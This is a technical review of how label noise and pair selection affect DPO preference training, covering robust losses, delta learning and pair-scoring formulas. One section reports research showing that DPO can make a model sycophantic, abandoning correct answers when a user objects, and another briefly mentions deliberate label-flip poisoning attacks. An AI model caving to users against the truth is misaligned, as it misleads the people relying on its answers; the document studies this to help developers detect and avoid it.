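UltraMix also beat TuluDPO on six other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the gains across all eight models ranged from 1.1 to 2.5 points. FsfairX did not score the benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, so the improvement cannot simply reflect what FsfairX scores highly.

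The label-order filter, which removes reversed pairs, improved the average score on both models when applied to each of the five datasets separately. But the UltraMix recipe with only this filter did worse than unfiltered TuluDPO. With Llama, it scored 13.8 on the MATH benchmark, against 22.7 for TuluDPO. This is probably because the filter does not control the mix of tasks, which changes when five datasets of very different quality are combined. Some of the filter's benefit may also come from removing near-ties rather than wrong labels, because a reward model's ranking is most likely to differ from the label when the two responses are close.

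### What one label can reveal

Even an observer who knows the true Bradley-Terry scores cannot identify every flipped label. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate how often such an observer would misjudge whether a label was flipped, given only that label and the scores. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the difference in scores. This is 27% for a difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3.

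More realistic noise rates make the problem harder. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped and one response's score leads by 1. If the label favours the lower-scoring response, Bayes' rule gives only a 23% chance that it was flipped and a 77% chance that the labeller did prefer that response. At a lead of 3, the chance of a flip rises to 69%. To identify every flip among $n$ pairs, the leads must be of the order of $\log n$, which is about 11 for a dataset the size of UltraFeedback. Most pairs of plausible answers have much smaller leads, so collecting a second independent label for the doubtful pairs helps more than analysing the first label more cleverly.

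### What flipped labels do to the policy

Imagine many labels on the same two responses. Every labeller prefers the better one, but a random share $e$ of the labels ends up reversed. As in the vote in the previous section, training settles where the implied preference matches the recorded share, so $\sigma(\beta\Delta)=1-e$, where $\Delta=m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the fitted change in margin. Solving for it gives

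$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

| Share flipped | Change in margin at beta = 0.1 | Growth in the odds of the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 3.5 billion times |
| 20% | 14 | 1 million times |
| 40% | 4 | 58 times |
| 50% | 0 | None |

When the same responses are compared repeatedly, random label noise weakens the learned preference but doesn't reverse it. If the reference model finds the two responses equally likely, the policy picks the better one 98% of the time even when 40% of the labels are wrong. This also holds when labellers' actual preferences differ. If 75% of them prefer response A and 20% of the labels are flipped, 65% of the recorded labels still favour A.

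In the usual dataset with one label per prompt, no other label on the same prompt can offset a wrong one. Wrong labels still partly average out across prompts, because the policy learns features that many pairs share. Suppose 10 of 100 pairs are mislabelled and the policy has learned a general feature of good answers. As this feature gets stronger, the correct pairs lose weight and the wrong ones gain it. When beta times the change in margin reaches 2.2, each correct pair has a weight of 0.1 and each wrong pair a weight of 0.9. The 90 correct pairs and the 10 wrong ones then have equal and opposite effects on the feature, so it stops growing.

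From this point the loss can fall further only if the policy learns details peculiar to individual pairs, such as an unusual phrase in one prompt. A language model has enough parameters to do this for every pair in the dataset, including the mislabelled ones. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same threshold by studying how flipped labels bias the gradient. With random flips, its condition for reducing the influence of suspicious data is met once the average weight of correctly labelled pairs drops below the flip rate. Reducing that influence earlier in training removes more signal than noise. This suggests that a short training run already gives some protection, since it can end before the policy memorises much.

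In a small experiment, Zhu and colleagues split 128 preference pairs into two halves by how clearly the starting model separated the chosen response from the rejected one. A reward model's rankings matched 83% of the labels in the clearer half and 59% in the other. Over 30 steps of DPO training, the loss fell almost as fast on the less clear half as on the clearer one.

### Experiments with injected noise

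To measure how much wrong labels harm training, researchers flip a known share of labels that they treat as correct. In an early study, Gao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model on summaries and dialogue. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "correct" labels and also scored the results, so its errors could not affect the comparison. Gao and colleagues tested flip rates from 5% to 50% and measured how often the trained model beat the SFT model.

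Below a flip rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%, and was harmful only when the labels were completely random. The formula for repeated comparisons predicts a similar curve. At the beta of 0.5 used in the study, and with equal starting odds, the policy would pick the better response 99% of the time at 10% noise, 94% at 20%, 84% at 30%, 69% at 40% and 50% at 50%. A team that sees good results at 20% noise may therefore be close to a steep drop in win rate.

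Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of label noise: random flips, flips concentrated on close pairs, and flips caused by random errors in the reward scores. All three did similar harm at equal rates. Raising beta did not help, which makes sense because a higher beta reduces what the policy learns from correct labels as well as from wrong ones. Increasing dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, made the results clearly worse.

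In newer experiments by Zhu and colleagues on the harmlessness portion of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, DPO also got steadily worse as more labels were flipped. The share of safe answers after DPO was 45% with 20% of labels flipped, 42% with 30% and 38% with 40%. However, noise does not always hurt. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write scoring rules for deciding which mothers a maternal health programme should call. Flipping 30% of the labels raised the average reward of the resulting decisions from 5,465 to 5,707. They suggest that the original labels were already very noisy and that the extra flips kept the model from fitting accidental patterns.

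Random flips are also a fairly mild test. Someone who reverses labels deliberately can choose the pairs that do the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies this threat. Honest labellers can also be consistently wrong, like the Chatbot Arena volunteers who seemed to prefer toxic answers. A policy trained on their votes learns the same bias, so methods that look for conflict between the policy and the labels will miss it.

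### Losses that assume a known flip rate

Let $z=\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and let $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$ be the ordinary DPO loss, so that $\ell(-z)$ is the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO (cDPO), from 2023, applies label smoothing. It treats each label as correct with probability $1-e$ and as wrong with probability $e$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=(1-e)\,\ell(z)+e\,\ell(-z)$$

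Robust DPO (rDPO), from 2024, subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(z)-e\,\ell(-z)}{1-2e}$$

We can show that this is unbiased by averaging over label errors for a pair whose true loss is $\ell(z)$. With probability $1-e$ the label is right and the formula applies as written. With probability $e$ the label is wrong, and $z$ and $-z$ swap. In the average, the $\ell(-z)$ terms cancel, and $\ell(z)$ has the coefficient $\big((1-e)^2-e^2\big)/(1-2e)=1$. At $e=0$ the loss reduces to DPO, and at $e=0.5$ the denominator is zero, because random labels contain no information about the true preference.

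The pair weights show that the two losses change DPO in opposite directions. If $\omega$ is the DPO weight, differentiating gives

$$\omega_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=\omega-e,\qquad \omega_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\omega+\frac{e}{1-2e}$$

The cDPO weight is zero when $\omega=e$ and negative when $\omega$ falls below $e$. With $e$ = 10% and beta = 0.1, the policy stops moving when the margin has changed by 22, the same point at which it would stop with repeated comparisons. This limits how far a single wrong label can push the policy, although the push is still in the wrong direction. The rDPO weight never reaches zero. With one label per pair, the rDPO loss keeps falling without limit as the policy fits the labels, so rDPO does not protect against memorising them. The rDPO loss is right on average over many possible sets of flipped labels, but a developer has only one set.

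Luo and colleagues relate both losses to a third, the exact negative log-likelihood of a label under a known flip rate $e$, $-\log\big[(1-e)\sigma(z)+e\,\sigma(-z)\big]$. The cDPO loss is an upper bound on this third loss. The table gives the weights under each loss for $e$ = 10%.

| Policy's position on the label | $z$ | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly against | −3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
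| Undecided | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| In favour | 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Strongly in favour | 5 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Only the exact likelihood sharply reduces the weight of a pair when the policy strongly contradicts its label, because the label is then more likely to be flipped than correct. The drawback is that correctly labelled pairs that the policy gets badly wrong also lose weight, because they look the same as flipped ones.

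### Estimating the reliability of each pair

A single flip rate cannot be right for both pairs that differ by an obvious factual error and pairs that differ subtly in tone. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the probability of a flipped label vary from pair to pair and includes it in the likelihood. According to Luo and colleagues, the method predicts this probability from measured features of each pair and recovers the true preferences only if that prediction model is correct.

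Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, needs no flip rate or features. It first runs ordinary DPO and then assigns each pair a reliability between 0 and 1. Pairs whose labels match the policy's ranking, or conflict with it only mildly, keep a reliability of exactly 1. Stronger conflicts lower the reliability, and at 0 the method treats the label as reversed. The method then alternates between training and reweighting. The first DPO run must produce a policy whose rankings are roughly correct, or the method will treat good labels as wrong.

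With 10–30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO's win rate did not fall as noise increased, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on the unflipped labels. The higher win rate suggests that the original labels also contained errors, or that RW-DPO has benefits unrelated to noise. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tests a method that estimates whether each pair is correct, flipped or tied. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was the best of the methods compared at flip rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%.

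Language models can also judge reliability before training. SP2DPO, by He and colleagues, multiplies the judges' ratings of the size of each difference by their confidence in it, and uses the product to set each pair's beta between 0.03 and 0.3. Doubtful labels get a low beta, which makes their gradient much weaker when the policy contradicts them. The effect reverses once the policy has fitted the pairs. Beyond a change in margin of about 10, a pair with a beta of 0.03 has a larger gradient than one with a beta of 0.3, whose loss has already levelled off. Compared with DPO at a single tuned beta, SP2DPO improved length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for two of four models.

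### Distributionally robust weighting

Another approach is to train for the worst case within a set of plausible datasets. Dr.DPO defines this set as everything within a certain KL divergence of the observed data. According to Zhu and colleagues, this gives each pair a single weight. The user must choose how much deviation to allow, but doesn't need to specify a flip rate. Kim and colleagues object that such a set also includes strange prompts and responses that the model will never encounter, which makes training too cautious. Their method, DPO-PRO, allows only the labels to differ from the observed data.

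DPO-PRO needs a probability $q$ that the first response is better, for example from asking a judge model the same question ten times. It then moves this probability against whatever the policy currently favours:

$$\hat p=q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

The number $\rho$ sets the amount of doubt, and $\hat p$ stays between 0 and 1. With $\rho$ = 0.1 and $q$ = 0.8, a policy that favours the first response trains towards a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.8. With $q$ = 0.55, the target is 0.39 when the policy favours the first response and 0.71 when it favours the second, so the policy learns to have no preference. If the dataset has only yes-or-no labels, $q$ is 0 or 1, the square-root term is zero, and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO.

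DPO-PRO's results were mixed. On UltraFeedback with 30% of labels flipped, it won 33–35% of comparisons with the dataset's chosen responses, while DPO won 36% and Dr.DPO 39%. With 60% flipped, DPO-PRO led with 28–29%, against 27% for DPO and just under 26% for Dr.DPO. But at 60% most of the labels are wrong, so a method that learns less from them has an advantage.

### Weighting individual tokens

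All the methods so far treat a response as a unit. A rejected answer can contain correct reasoning, and a chosen one can contain a mistake, so Zhu and colleagues' method, PORT (November 2026), weights tokens instead. It collects the probabilities that the policy gives to all tokens in a training batch and converts each into a percentile rank. For position $t$ in a pair, $F_{w,t}$ is the rank of the chosen response's token and $F_{l,t}$ that of the rejected response's token. The contribution of that position to the DPO margin is then multiplied by

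$$w_t=\gamma\,e^{-\rho(F_{l,t}-F_{w,t})}$$

where $\rho$ is a different constant from the one in DPO-PRO. A position therefore counts for less when the policy finds the rejected token much more probable than the chosen one.

PORT needs only the two constants, which Zhu and colleagues tuned on validation data. It does not need a flip rate or a reward model. They tested it on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for instruction following, with 30% of labels flipped. The table shows win rates judged by a GPT model and averaged over three runs.

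| Method | What it must know about the noise | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Nothing | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| cDPO | Flip rate | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| rDPO | Flip rate | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| Dr.DPO | How far the data may deviate | 61.6% | 52.5% |
| PORT | Nothing, but has two tuned constants | 67.6% | 53.6% |

When 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF were flipped at random, the share of safe answers was 53% for PORT, 48% for Dr.DPO and 38% for DPO. When the flips were concentrated on close pairs, the share fell to 49% for PORT and 44% for Dr.DPO, and stayed at 38% for DPO.

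These gains may not come from finding bad tokens. In PORT's theory, the weights should depend on the flip probability and the size of each token's gradient. The method uses the percentile difference as a proxy for both, but its correlation with their product was 0.45, so it explains only about a fifth of the variation in that product. PORT also compares tokens at the same position in two answers, although different answers rarely express the same thing at the same position.

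With $\gamma$ = 1.5 and $\rho$ = 0.3, PORT keeps every weight between 1.1 and 2.0, so even the most suspicious token counts for more than it would under DPO. PORT therefore also acts like DPO with a beta about 1.5 times as large, and only a comparison with DPO at that higher beta could separate this effect from that of reweighting tokens. SamS, which selects training examples instead of reweighting tokens, came within 3 points of PORT on Llama and matched it on Qwen, at 53.8%.

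## Choosing which responses to pair

A correctly labelled pair can still be a poor training example. Two answers of nearly equal quality give the model little information about what makes an answer good, and pairing a long good answer with a short bad one teaches it to favour length as well as quality. Developers usually have several responses to each prompt, from one model or many, so they must decide which to use as the chosen response and which as the rejected one.

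### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones

Pan and colleagues varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. They started with Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which had been through SFT but no preference training. They trained it on 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and, in separate runs, on 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2. For each prompt, they scored responses from several sources with a reward model and sorted five of them into tiers from best to worst. The table gives the UltraFeedback results, averaged over three runs. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions.

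| Chosen | Rejected | Gap in mean reward | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | – | – | 12.7 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 77.0 | 61.3 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 76.9 | 58.6 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 76.7 | 59.4 |
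| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 | 76.0 | 58.7 |

Improving the chosen response raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response moved it by at most 2.9. The low-over-worst and best-over-low datasets have similar gaps between chosen and rejected responses, but the models trained on them score 8.7 points apart.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rejected response has a limited effect. This is right in relative terms, but the effect isn't zero. Pairing the best response as chosen with the worst as rejected gave the highest score on four of the five benchmarks, with a lead of almost 3 points over the next best option on TruthfulQA.

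The pattern was similar on Open Assistant 2, where AlpacaEval scores ranged from 15.2 to 20.9 as the chosen response improved and from 19.2 to 20.9 as the rejected one changed. However, all of these runs lowered the IFEval score, by 1.6 to 7.8 points.

### Gap against quality

Replacing a mediocre chosen response with a good one also widens the gap between it and the rejected response. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues built four more UltraFeedback datasets with large or small gaps and better or worse chosen responses. They then made two others by keeping the chosen responses and replacing the rejected ones.

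| Mean reward of chosen response | Gap to rejected response | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

When the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses was nearly equal, better chosen responses added 8.7 AlpacaEval points at a large gap and 7.1 at a small one. When the chosen responses were identical, a wider gap added 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. Each extra point of reward therefore added 2.3 to 4.0 AlpacaEval points when it came from better chosen responses and 0.3 to 0.9 when it came from a wider gap. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from wider gaps, but the chosen responses in those comparisons were better too.

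The measured gains partly depend on the benchmark. A reward model defined "quality" and a GPT model judged the AlpacaEval answers, so a style that both models score highly would raise both the quality ratings and the AlpacaEval results. In the large-gap comparison, improving the chosen responses added 3.0 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but only 0.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

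### Sampling from the policy

Suppose the chosen responses stay fixed, but the rejected ones are fresh samples from the policy at every step. Pan and colleagues show that DPO then behaves almost like SFT on the chosen responses. When beta is small, every pair weight stays close to 0.5, so the average push from the rejected side is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

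The last sum is always one, so its gradient is zero. Lowering the probability of responses sampled from the policy therefore has no effect on average. This leaves the SFT gradient, multiplied by half of beta, and a weaker pull towards the reference model.

SFT and DPO with fresh samples gave similar results in the experiment. Using UltraFeedback's best responses, SFT scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval and DPO with fresh samples scored 37.6. They differed by less than a point on the other four benchmarks. But ordinary offline DPO, which used the same chosen responses and the worst rejected ones, did better than both on those four. It beat DPO with fresh samples by 2.8 points on MMLU, 2.9 on IFEval and 4.2 on TruthfulQA. A fixed set of bad answers can therefore teach the model something that SFT does not, which is further evidence that the rejected responses matter.

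The result does not apply to online methods that rank two fresh samples against each other, because the labels carry new information about the policy's own responses. Pan and colleagues tested a low-compute version of this. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, they sampled eight responses from the SFT model before training and kept the one with the highest reward. If this response scored above the dataset's chosen response, it became the new chosen response and the old one became the rejected response. Otherwise, the sampled response became the rejected response.

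With high-quality chosen responses, this raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 at 10% and 39.2 at 20%. GSM8K rose by more than a point, while TruthfulQA fell by about 2. With lower-quality chosen responses, the reported gain at 10% was 1.9 points, which is probably too high. It was calculated from the low tier's score of 25.8, but the reward statistics show that the mixed dataset used the medium tier, which scored 26.7. Against that baseline, the gain is 1.0 point.

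The procedure also never lowers the reward of a chosen response and sometimes raises it, so some of the benefit may come from the chosen responses being better, regardless of which model wrote them.

### Delta learning

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO does not need chosen responses that are better than the model's own. They hypothesise that a pair of weak responses can improve a stronger model as long as the chosen one is better than the rejected one in some useful way.

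In one experiment, a model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings cut the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference cut it to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both responses left it at 6.1. The model had learned from the difference within each pair whether to write more or fewer headings, and it went far beyond the numbers in the examples.

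In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues applied the idea to general post-training. They used the prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data, for which GPT-4o had picked the best answers from a pool of strong models. They generated every chosen response with one small model and every rejected response with a smaller model of the same family, without judging any pair. They started from the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model as Pan and colleagues.

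| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Average after DPO, 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | – | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The pairs from the 3B and 1.5B Qwen models worked as well as the Tülu 3 data, although GPT-4o rated their chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44. GPT-4o's judgements matched the size rule on 80.5% of these pairs, and relabelling the pairs with those judgements lowered the average only from 63.4 to 62.9.

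Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models. Performance rose as the gap in GPT-4o's ratings widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Gains were smaller when the chosen responses came from a model much weaker than the one being trained, but once those responses matched the trained model's level, improving them further added little.

Two datasets made the trained model worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. The log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

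Their theoretical explanation uses logistic regression. Two weak teachers label the data, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels. Each teacher's parameters point partly in the right direction and partly in wrong ones. Subtracting the weaker teacher's parameters from the stronger teacher's leaves a vector that still points partly in the right direction. In a high-dimensional model, the remaining errors rarely line up with the student's own, so the student improves at first. If training continues too long, it also learns the teachers' errors.

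### Delta learning in Olmo 3 and in reasoning models

Ettinger and colleagues adopted delta learning for Olmo 3 after finding that further SFT on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made their model worse. The same responses were useful as the chosen responses in preference pairs, with rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B.

Their work on the non-reasoning version shows that preference data is less effective when the gap is too small. They updated an older pipeline, in which a GPT model ranks responses from a pool, by using stronger models throughout. The new data did no better than the old, averaging 55.4 over nine benchmarks compared with 55.5. Including weak models in every comparison raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst response raised it to 57.4. Delta pairs alone gave 57.6, and the two kinds of pairs together gave 60.4.

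In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on mathematical reasoning with an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Pairing responses from a 7B and a 3B model, without checking the answers, worked about as well as pairing verified right and wrong solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. When they replaced the 7B model with stronger ones, mathematics scores barely changed, but science and coding scores kept rising.

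Lee and colleagues also sorted solutions from a single model by whether the final answer was right. Training on pairs that preferred a right answer to a wrong one raised the mathematics average from 71.1 to 73.0. Pairs of two wrong answers raised it to 71.9, and even pairs that preferred a wrong answer to a right one helped. They infer that the model learns mostly from the quality of the reasoning, but the gains are small enough that some of them could be a general effect of DPO training on mathematical text.

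### Whether the two findings conflict

Pan et al. and Geng et al. trained the same SFT model, so their different conclusions cannot come from different starting models. Most of their results are compatible. Both found that widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses adds little once the difference is clear, and that poor chosen responses limit the gains.

Geng et al. and Pan et al. seem to disagree about whether better chosen responses keep helping, partly because of the choice of benchmark. In both papers, AlpacaEval scores varied greatly with the source of the chosen responses, from 15.8 to 36.1 in Geng et al. However, Geng et al. base their conclusion that quality stops mattering on an average of 11 benchmarks, most of which vary much less. In Pan et al., replacing low-quality chosen responses with the best ones added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval but only about 1 point each on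 IFEval and GSM8K.

The range of response quality may also differ between the two papers. If the lower tiers used by Pan and colleagues were worse than the SFT model's own answers, both papers' findings would imply a large benefit from replacing them. This is a guess, because nobody has rated the two sets of responses on the same scale.

Researchers disagree about whether a model can become much better than its chosen responses. Pan and colleagues call this expectation "intuitively unreasonable", but Geng and colleagues observed it happening, and the formula that Pan and colleagues derived for the optimal policy allows it. At the usual small betas, the formula magnifies any difference between chosen and rejected responses, so the policy can go well beyond its examples, for better or worse.

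The chosen responses in a preference dataset should therefore be at least about as good as the model's own, and the rejected ones clearly worse. Improving the chosen responses further mainly raises chat scores.

### What a fixed pair of generators also teaches

Two models differ in more than quality. If one writes all the chosen responses and the other all the rejected ones, DPO can learn any habit that tells them apart. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure how well a single feature, such as the use of bullet points, predicts the label. If the chosen model shows the feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, guessing from this feature alone is right with probability

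$$\mathrm{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones use bullet points, bullet points predict the label 75% of the time, regardless of the responses' quality. Adding more prompts does not help, because every new pair has the same bias. With many generators, each model's responses are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so the effects of its habits partly cancel out.

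Curci and colleagues regenerated the responses in a preference dataset made for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using a single pair of models for each new dataset. The original data, in which a judge ranked responses from many models, raised the OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. The single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters also gained less from single-pair data than from the original data.

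The larger Qwen3 and Gemma 2 models wrote the longer answer in more than 80% of pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length bias but still gave poor results. On mathematics prompts, a simple classifier using only formatting features separated chosen from rejected responses well for one pair of models (an AUROC of 83%, where 50% is chance) and perfectly for another.

Using nine generators without a judge improved on single pairs by 0.4 to 1.2 points for three of the four models tested, but the results remained far behind those from the judged data. So variety explains only part of the difference. Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting cues and retrain, which would have tested the cues' effect directly.

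Their results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues. In that study, pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B matched the OLMo 2 preference data when used to tune a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and 54.8 with the OLMo 2 data. The two studies used different generators, with mostly smaller or older models on one side, so either could be right for its own setting. Given this uncertainty, it is sensible to combine delta pairs with judged ones, as the Olmo 3 recipe does.

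The size rule also works badly when the two models are close in strength. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) paired responses from Gemma 2 9B and the weaker Mistral 7B, and a reward model preferred Gemma's response in about 70% of pairs. Training on the reward model's labels raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model's AlpacaEval score from 14.2 to 20.0, whereas always labelling Gemma's response as chosen lowered it to 10.3. The trained model also picked up stylistic habits such as Gemma's emojis.

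### Unwanted behaviour from stronger models

A stronger model can have worse habits than a weaker one, and DPO can transfer those habits to the model being trained even if no response in the dataset displays them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Training on the delta pairs alone gave 35%, and training on the same pairs with their labels reversed gave 0.6%. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses in those pairs, abandons correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B.

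The dataset contains almost no conversations in which a user disputes an answer, and none in which the assistant wrongly gives in. Even so, across 15 pairs of generators, the log ratio of the two generators' rates of wrongly giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. SFT on the chosen responses raised this rate less than half as much as DPO did, which suggests that the difference between the two generators matters more than imitation of the stronger one. Six other preference losses, including reference-free ones, had at least as large an effect as DPO, so switching to one of them would not fix the problem.

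Judged pairs from a pool of 23 models raised the rate by less than half as much as the full dataset did, which is another reason to mix sources. Ordinary safety tests may not detect such a change. The safety score of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 89.5 before DPO and 89.9 after it, though the 32-billion-parameter version's score fell from 92.1 to 88.9. A developer who takes chosen responses from a stronger model should therefore compare that model with the source of the rejected responses on the behaviours that matter.

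### How bad the rejected response should be

Sampling both responses from the model being trained avoids most differences between generators. The usual method is to sample about five responses, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that AlpacaEval scores fluctuated or fell as the number of samples grew, even though the best of 200 responses is usually better than the best of five.

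To find out why, they drew 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards. They then picked seven responses: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. They made one dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and trained four models on every dataset.

The best rejected response was usually the one at $\mu-2\sigma$. Paired with the response at $\mu+2\sigma$, it brought Llama 3 8B Instruct to 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu+\sigma$ gave only 34.6%. The pairs with the widest gap had the lowest training loss but not the best results, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. A plausible reason is that the lowest of 200 responses is often obviously broken, so the model can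 fit the pair without learning much about ordinary mistakes.

This doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues' finding that the worst rejected response worked best, because their worst response came from the lowest of five tiers and wasn't the lowest of 200 samples.

Generating 200 samples per prompt takes too much compute for most developers, so Xiao and colleagues instead reject the lowest-reward response among five random samples and choose the highest-reward response among all samples. With this rule, performance improved as the number of samples grew, up to a point. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but for normally distributed rewards it lies on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of 200 lies about 2.7 below. The rejected response's exact position therefore seems less important than avoiding both near-ties and extreme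 failures.

### Measuring a pair with DCRM

Two candidate pairs can have the same reward gap although one differs in a single mistake and the other in length, structure and tone as well. Huang and Goyal's distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) favours the pair with fewer incidental differences:

$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $r_\Delta$ is the reward gap, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute value of the reference margin. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other.

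Suppose one pair has a reward gap of 0.04, an edit distance of 500 and a reference margin of 100. Its DCRM is 0.0100/601, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. Another pair has a smaller gap of 0.03, but an edit distance of 200 and a reference margin of 30. Its DCRM is 0.0075/231, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so it ranks higher.

Across the training runs, a dataset's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval. The reward gap alone correlated at 0.43, and the two distances at −0.51 and −0.55. Datasets that paired responses from the same model had the highest DCRM and mostly gave the best results. Training Llama 2 7B on pairs of its own responses raised its AlpacaEval score from 12.6 to 22.4, while training it on judged pairs from two other models raised it to 14.1.

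Huang and Goyal also used DCRM to choose pairs from an existing pool of responses. With Llama 3.2's own responses, choosing pairs by DCRM instead of by the largest reward gap cut the average edit distance between paired responses from 434 to 356 and the reference margin from 120 to 64, while the reward gap fell only from 0.042 to 0.036. Llama 3.2 improved with all three pools they tried.

The formula has some arbitrary features. It adds edit distance, measured in tokens, to log-probabilities, and because edit distance grows with length, the formula favours short responses. It also depends on the reward model's scale. The rewards in these experiments differed by a few hundredths, a range in which the logistic function is almost a straight line. With a reward model whose scores differ by 5 or 10, the numerator would be close to 0.5 for most pairs, and only the distances would matter. One should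 therefore rescale the rewards before using the formula.

### Building pairs from k sampled responses

These results suggest the following procedure for a developer with an SFT model, a reward model and a set of prompts.

1. Sample $k$ responses to each prompt from the SFT model. Five is a common minimum, and Pan and colleagues used eight at a temperature of 0.6. If the dataset already has a good response, add it to the pool.
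2. Score all the responses. Remove broken ones before calculating the mean and standard deviation, unless the model often produces them and needs to learn not to.
3. Take the response with the highest score as chosen. If even this one is poor, get a better response from another model or drop the prompt.
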